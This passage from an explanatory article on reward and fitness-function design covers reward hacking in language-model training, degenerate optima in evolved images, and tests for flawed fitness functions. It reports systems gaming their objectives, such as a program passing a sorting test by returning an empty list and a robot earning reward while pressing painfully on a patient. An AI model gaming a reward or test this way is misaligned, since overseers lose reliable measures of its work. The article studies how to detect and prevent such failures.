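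Wang and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google model, with two reward models trained on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger model not used in training judged the results. The transformed sum did better at every strength of the KL penalty. Models trained on the raw sum usually did badly on either helpfulness or harmlessness, and got worse when training moved them far from the starting model.

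Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly, then levels off. They use the sigmoid without the logarithm, so the reward lies between 0 and 1, and an answer equal to the reference gets 0.5. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on about 33,000 examples and compared several rewards after one pass through the data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the answers with those of the starting model on a standard benchmark. The win rates in the table are corrected for answer length.

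| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest reward so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the raw reward ruined the model, and clipping did not help, possibly because the clipping range depended on the mean reward, so the limit could rise with the scores. A fixed ceiling worked better. In a separate comparison, limiting the reward to 5 reduced the damage, as did a stronger KL penalty. The log-sigmoid may have done worse because it has no lower bound, so one very poor answer can produce a large negative reward. But this comparison used a different model and different settings from those of Wang and colleagues, and the two studies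 don't show when each transform works best.

The sigmoid's benefits were also narrower than the table suggests. Fu and colleagues report that it had only a limited effect on the best version of the model reached during training. Its main advantage was that the model stayed good for longer, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped. In further tests on four models, the raw reward seriously damaged the two largest, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and the sigmoid prevented this. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of answers from the sigmoid runs and agreed with the automatic judge on about 75 per cent of them.

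Fu and colleagues describe two 2026 studies of errors that bounds don't address. The first found that rewarding only correct final answers can also reward invalid reasoning that happens to reach them. A program that passes a sorting test by returning an empty list is a similar case. That study's remedy was to assess the intermediate steps, which adds information instead of reshaping the score. The second study estimates how a reward model's bias varies with answer length and corrects for it.

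### How far the parallel holds

These systems may differ too much from evolution for the results to carry over. Language-model training follows gradients, which depend on the size of each reward. It also starts from a model that already writes sensible text, and usually penalizes moving away from that model. Image evolution often starts from random genotypes and has no such penalty.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to the critic, a second network that predicts future rewards and becomes unstable when rewards vary too widely. Their results with GRPO, a training method that compares answers within a group and needs no separate critic, support this explanation, because the sigmoid made less difference there. Tournament selection has no critic either, and a sigmoid applied to the total fitness would not change which candidates win. A hard cap does carry over to tournament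 selection, because it creates ties and so changes which candidates win.

Evolution lacks this penalty, which is a reason to expect more trouble. A language model has to move away from good text before its answers become worthless, whereas an image search may start among worthless images. Elitism can also keep a single candidate with a large error for the rest of a run. Limiting a search to an image generator's outputs is a rough substitute for the penalty, but Hall and Yaman's automatic search still ended in blurred pictures.

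The objection applies less to the theory of threshold selection, because the theory assumes neither gradients nor a penalty. Transforming rewards before adding them doesn't depend on gradients either. In Wang and colleagues' example, the balanced answer would tie with the lopsided one in a tournament that used the raw sum, and would beat it in one that used the transformed sum.

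## How can a fitness function be tested for degenerate optima?

People noticed most of the failures described so far only when they looked at the results. A designer can find many of them sooner by testing the fitness function itself. The table sets out one procedure. The evidence for its steps comes from separate studies, several of them on robots and self-driving cars.

| When | Test | Sign of trouble |
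|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Score trivial candidates beside valued examples | A trivial candidate ranks higher |
| Before a run | Run each term alone | The search ends in worthless images |
| During a run | Record each term's share of fitness, and some measures outside the formula | One term decides almost everything, or an outside measure leaves its usual range |
| After a run | Inspect the highest scorers | A person or an independent measure rates them poorly |

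### Scoring trivial candidates before a run

The easiest test is to score trivial images alongside images that the designer values, without running a search. The trivial images can include blank canvases, noise, mirrored noise, a smooth gradient and a single square. If the fitness function ranks a trivial image above the valued ones, it needs revising, because a search that finds the trivial image will keep it.

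This test would have ruled out the plain sum of entropy and symmetry, since mirrored noise scored higher than the ordinary picture. But the version with a tent on entropy would have passed if the set had contained only the original four images, without the mirrored noise with 64 grey levels. The trivial set therefore has to include images made to hit the formula's targets, and the designer should repeat the test after every change to a bound or weight.

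In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied a test of this kind to reward functions, the reinforcement learning counterpart of fitness functions. They compared the scores of a car that stays parked and one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published reward functions for self-driving cars that allowed this comparison, seven scored the crash higher.

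For example, suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres of a 10-kilometre trip and loses 20 points for a crash. If it crashes halfway, it finishes with 30 points, while a parked car has none. Raising the penalty to 100 points puts the parked car ahead, 0 to −50. But a completed trip earns 100 points, so a car that completes one trip in three and crashes halfway through the other two averages 0, the same as the parked car.

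Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for all nine functions. Even for the strictest function, the break-even crash rate was about 2,000 times their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Ranking a clearly good candidate above a clearly bad one is therefore a weak test of a fitness function.

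A designer can make the test stricter by degrading a valued picture in stages, for example by replacing 10, 20 and then 30 per cent of its pixels with noise, and checking that the score falls each time. The plain sum of entropy and symmetry would rise instead, because the added noise raises entropy faster than it lowers symmetry. *Fréchet ChemNet Distance* (2018) tests measures for molecule design in a similar way, by recording how each measure responds to sets of real molecules with a known flaw, such as a high logP or too little variety.

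Another option is to build a cheating candidate by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines standard reward functions for teaching simulated humanoid robots to walk or crawl. The researchers scripted one controller that hopped while facing backwards and another that rocked in place. Both earned rewards comparable to the best trained controllers' rewards.

### Running each term alone

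Running the search on a single term shows where the full search may end up if that term dominates. Machado and colleagues found the black square through such single-measure runs. These runs should use the same encoding as the final search, since the encoding also affects the results.

Den Heijer and Eiben scored the images from each search with the measures that had guided the others. Their program evolved mathematical expressions, each with its own colour table. They tested four measures: Machado and Cardoso's ratio of image complexity to processing complexity, the bell curve, closeness to a fractal dimension of 1.35, and the average of all three. They did ten runs with each measure, using a population of 200 images for 10 generations. They kept the runs short because populations of that size had tended to converge on one or two images and their offspring. They saved the five fittest images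 from each run, or fifty per measure. The table shows the average scores.

| Images evolved for | Complexity ratio | Bell curve | Fractal dimension | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity ratio | 0.096 | 0.246 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Bell curve | 0.035 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.199 |
| Fractal dimension | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Combined | 0.049 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.081 |

The images evolved for each single measure had the highest average on that measure, as expected. But the images evolved for the combined measure ranked only third of four on it, which suggests that this search stopped well short of its optimum.

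The fractal-dimension scores have a different problem. The measure is a tent function, which is zero outside a limited range, and most images apparently fell outside that range. All the images from the other searches scored zero. Even the images evolved for this measure averaged only 0.136, with a standard deviation of 0.305, so probably fewer than ten of the fifty scored well above zero. One or two lucky runs could have produced all of those.

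The zeros also don't match the printed formula, max(0, 1 − |1.35 − d|), which gives at least 0.35 to any image with a dimension d between 1 and 2. According to the text, only dimensions between 1.1 and 1.6 score above zero, which would require a slope four times as steep. Scoring a straight line, which has dimension 1, would have exposed the discrepancy, because the printed formula gives it 0.65 and the steeper version gives it 0. A test set should include a few candidates like this, whose scores the designer can work out by hand.

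Den Heijer and Eiben took high cross-scores as a sign that a measure suits many kinds of image. These scores need careful interpretation because a blank canvas can also score well on several measures. No people rated the images, so the table shows how the measures relate to one another but not whether the images were good.

### Recording the terms during a run

A term's average contribution to fitness doesn't show how much it influences selection. For a weighted sum F, a better figure for the share of term i is

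share = Cov(wᵢfᵢ, F) / Var(F)

calculated over the candidates in one generation. The shares add up to 1. A negative share means that fitter candidates tend to do worse on that term, so the search is sacrificing it. If the formula multiplies its terms, the same calculation works on their logarithms.

In den Heijer and Eiben's combined runs, the complexity ratio made up about 20 per cent of the average total fitness. Based on the published standard deviations, it accounted for only about 3 per cent of the differences among the saved images.

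Eureka, one of the methods compared in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, gives a language model a record of how each reward term changed during training, and the model uses it to revise the reward formula.

The designer should also track a few measures that are not used in selection. For images, the correlation between neighbouring pixels is a good choice because it is close to zero for noise, mirrored or not, and high for most pictures. The normal range for each measure can come from the valued examples or from records of searches guided by people, such as those of Ekárt and colleagues, who monitored several measures throughout their interactive sessions. If fitness keeps rising while one of these measures leaves its normal range, the designer should look at the images.

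An outside measure helps only if it can vary independently of the terms in the fitness function. McCormack and Cruz Gambardella (2022), in *Complexity and aesthetics in generative and evolutionary art*, found a correlation of 0.99 between entropy and compressed size in a set of line drawings, so tracking one while selecting on the other would add almost nothing for those drawings. *Visual art inspired by the collective feeding behavior of sand-bubbler crabs* (2017) similarly reports that when one of three aesthetic measures guided the image-making, the other two gave similar results, which suggested that the measures were more closely related than the study had assumed.

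### Inspecting the highest scorers

Degenerate optima are easier to find among the highest-scoring images than in a random sample. Suppose a run scores 10,000 images and the top ten are degenerate. A random sample of twenty has a 98 per cent chance of missing all ten, while the top twenty includes them all. Picking images by hand can also hide faults. Den Heijer and Eiben chose nine typical images from each set of fifty, because some runs had ended with five near-copies. That suited their comparison of styles, but a designer looking for faults needs to see the near-copies.

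If a top-scoring candidate looks wrong, Knox and colleagues suggest changing it just enough to remove the flaw and scoring it again to check whether the fitness function rewards that flaw. For a noisy picture, this could mean smoothing away the noise. If the score drops, the function rewards the noise. If it rises or stays the same, the noise probably came from the encoding or from a search that stopped too early.

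In the humanoid tests, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75 per cent of the standard reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The weaker controllers looked no better, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were zero. Controllers could therefore earn a high reward without moving naturally, but the result doesn't show that pursuing the reward made the movement worse. There were only two raters, and both were co-authors of the study.

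The raters could judge only what the video showed. One simulated robot, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the task's standard reward but badly on a separate measure of human preference. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video, so here the separate measure was more useful than a viewer's judgment. Images are easier to judge, if people see them at full size.

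A measure that the search doesn't optimize can still have the same flaws as the fitness function. For example, uninterpretable images can raise the coverage score for the AI Picbreeder archives. Human judgement is the safer check when the goal is to please people.

### Why average agreement is weak evidence

Designers often justify a term by showing that it agrees with people's ratings of existing images. McCormack and Cruz Gambardella tested how far this agreement carries over from one set of images to another. They calculated ten measures for three collections:

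- 1,774 images of simulated organic forms, which the artist Andy Lomas had evolved and rated from 0 to 10
- 53 line drawings from a program by McCormack, with his own ratings
- 2,500 forms designed for 3D printing, which had a score for physical complexity but no artist's ratings.

The table gives the correlations for six of the measures.

| Measure | Lomas's ratings | McCormack's ratings | Physical complexity |
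|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Compressed size | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| JPEG complexity | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Structural complexity | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Number of contour lines | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Closeness to a fractal dimension of 1.35 | −0.39 | −0.46 | −0.43 |

The measure that best matched the artist's ratings differed between the two collections. JPEG complexity correlated strongly with Lomas's ratings (0.87) but weakly with McCormack's (0.27). With only 53 drawings, McCormack's figure is uncertain by about 0.25 either way, but even its upper end is far below Lomas's. Lomas's zeros also complicate the comparison, because a zero can mean either that the program failed to produce a form or that he left the image unrated.

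Both artists tended to prefer images with a higher fractal dimension, but the score for closeness to a target of 1.35, taken from earlier studies of preference, fell as their ratings rose. Using this score as a fitness term would have been worse than having no fractal target, because it would have steered the search away from the images these artists liked.

McCormack and Cruz Gambardella also ran an online survey in which 201 people made 5,341 comparisons between pairs of images, choosing either the image they liked more or the one they found more complex. The correlation between the artist's rating and the public's liking was 0.03 for Lomas's forms and 0.16 for the line drawings. The first figure is uncertain because the comparisons were spread thinly over a large collection, and only 252 images had reliable enough ratings. Still, a formula fitted to one artist's taste may not suit anyone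 else. The researchers concluded that complexity measures can help with coarse sorting but cannot replace the designer's judgement.

Even a correlation of 0.87 is weak evidence that a measure is safe to maximise. If one worthless image were added to Lomas's collection, with a complexity four standard deviations above average and a rating two below, the correlation would fall only from 0.873 to about 0.864. Yet a search for high complexity would choose that image over almost everything else. A high correlation across all the images can mask failures among the few that score highest, which are the ones a search selects. Krol and McCormack's model failed on its top-scoring images despite its high correlation.

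Lomas evolved his test images by his own choices, so they also lack the images that a search on the measure itself would produce. The randomly generated images in *Creative Discovery using QD Search* have the same gap. A designer can fill part of it by running the search, adding the highest-scoring images to the test set and asking for new ratings.

### What the tests cannot catch

A list of known failures leaves out any that nobody has seen yet. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) address this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, where a designer checks that a reward works in the situations that come to mind, but the system later encounters a new one. They propose treating the reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the original situations, and having the system act cautiously elsewhere. In image evolution, this would mean distrusting a high score for any image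 unlike those in the test set, although the purpose of the search is often to find novel images.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions for self-driving cars, apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. One of these checks is whether a function accidentally encourages bad behaviour. The review considers this impractical to verify by hand in such a complex setting and suggests generating critical scenarios automatically. An evolutionary search can similarly generate test cases for images, since each degenerate winner can be added to the test set. But a fitness function that passes the enlarged test may have another degenerate optimum that the search has not yet reached.

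The valued examples can also be wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function's ranking matches a person's preferences, and warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

Repeated tuning weakens the final check. If a designer tries twenty equally good formulas and keeps the one with the best score on a held-out measure, chance alone will put the winner's score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained system behaved well. A reward tuned this way may fit one learning method or length of training and fail with another.

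Knox and colleagues accept changes to a reward when the designer has learned something about the goal from watching the results. Someone who sees a run of grey images and realises that colour matters should add a colour term. Adjusting the weights until the held-out score improves is different, because it makes that score part of the selection process.

The designer can keep one set of examples for tuning and another for a single final test. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did something similar with a system that writes reward functions. The paper compared 24 versions of the system on four robot tasks, then evaluated the chosen version on 21 tasks and checked that its ranking held without the seven tasks used during development. If a formula fails its final test and the designer revises it, the new version needs fresh examples or new judges.
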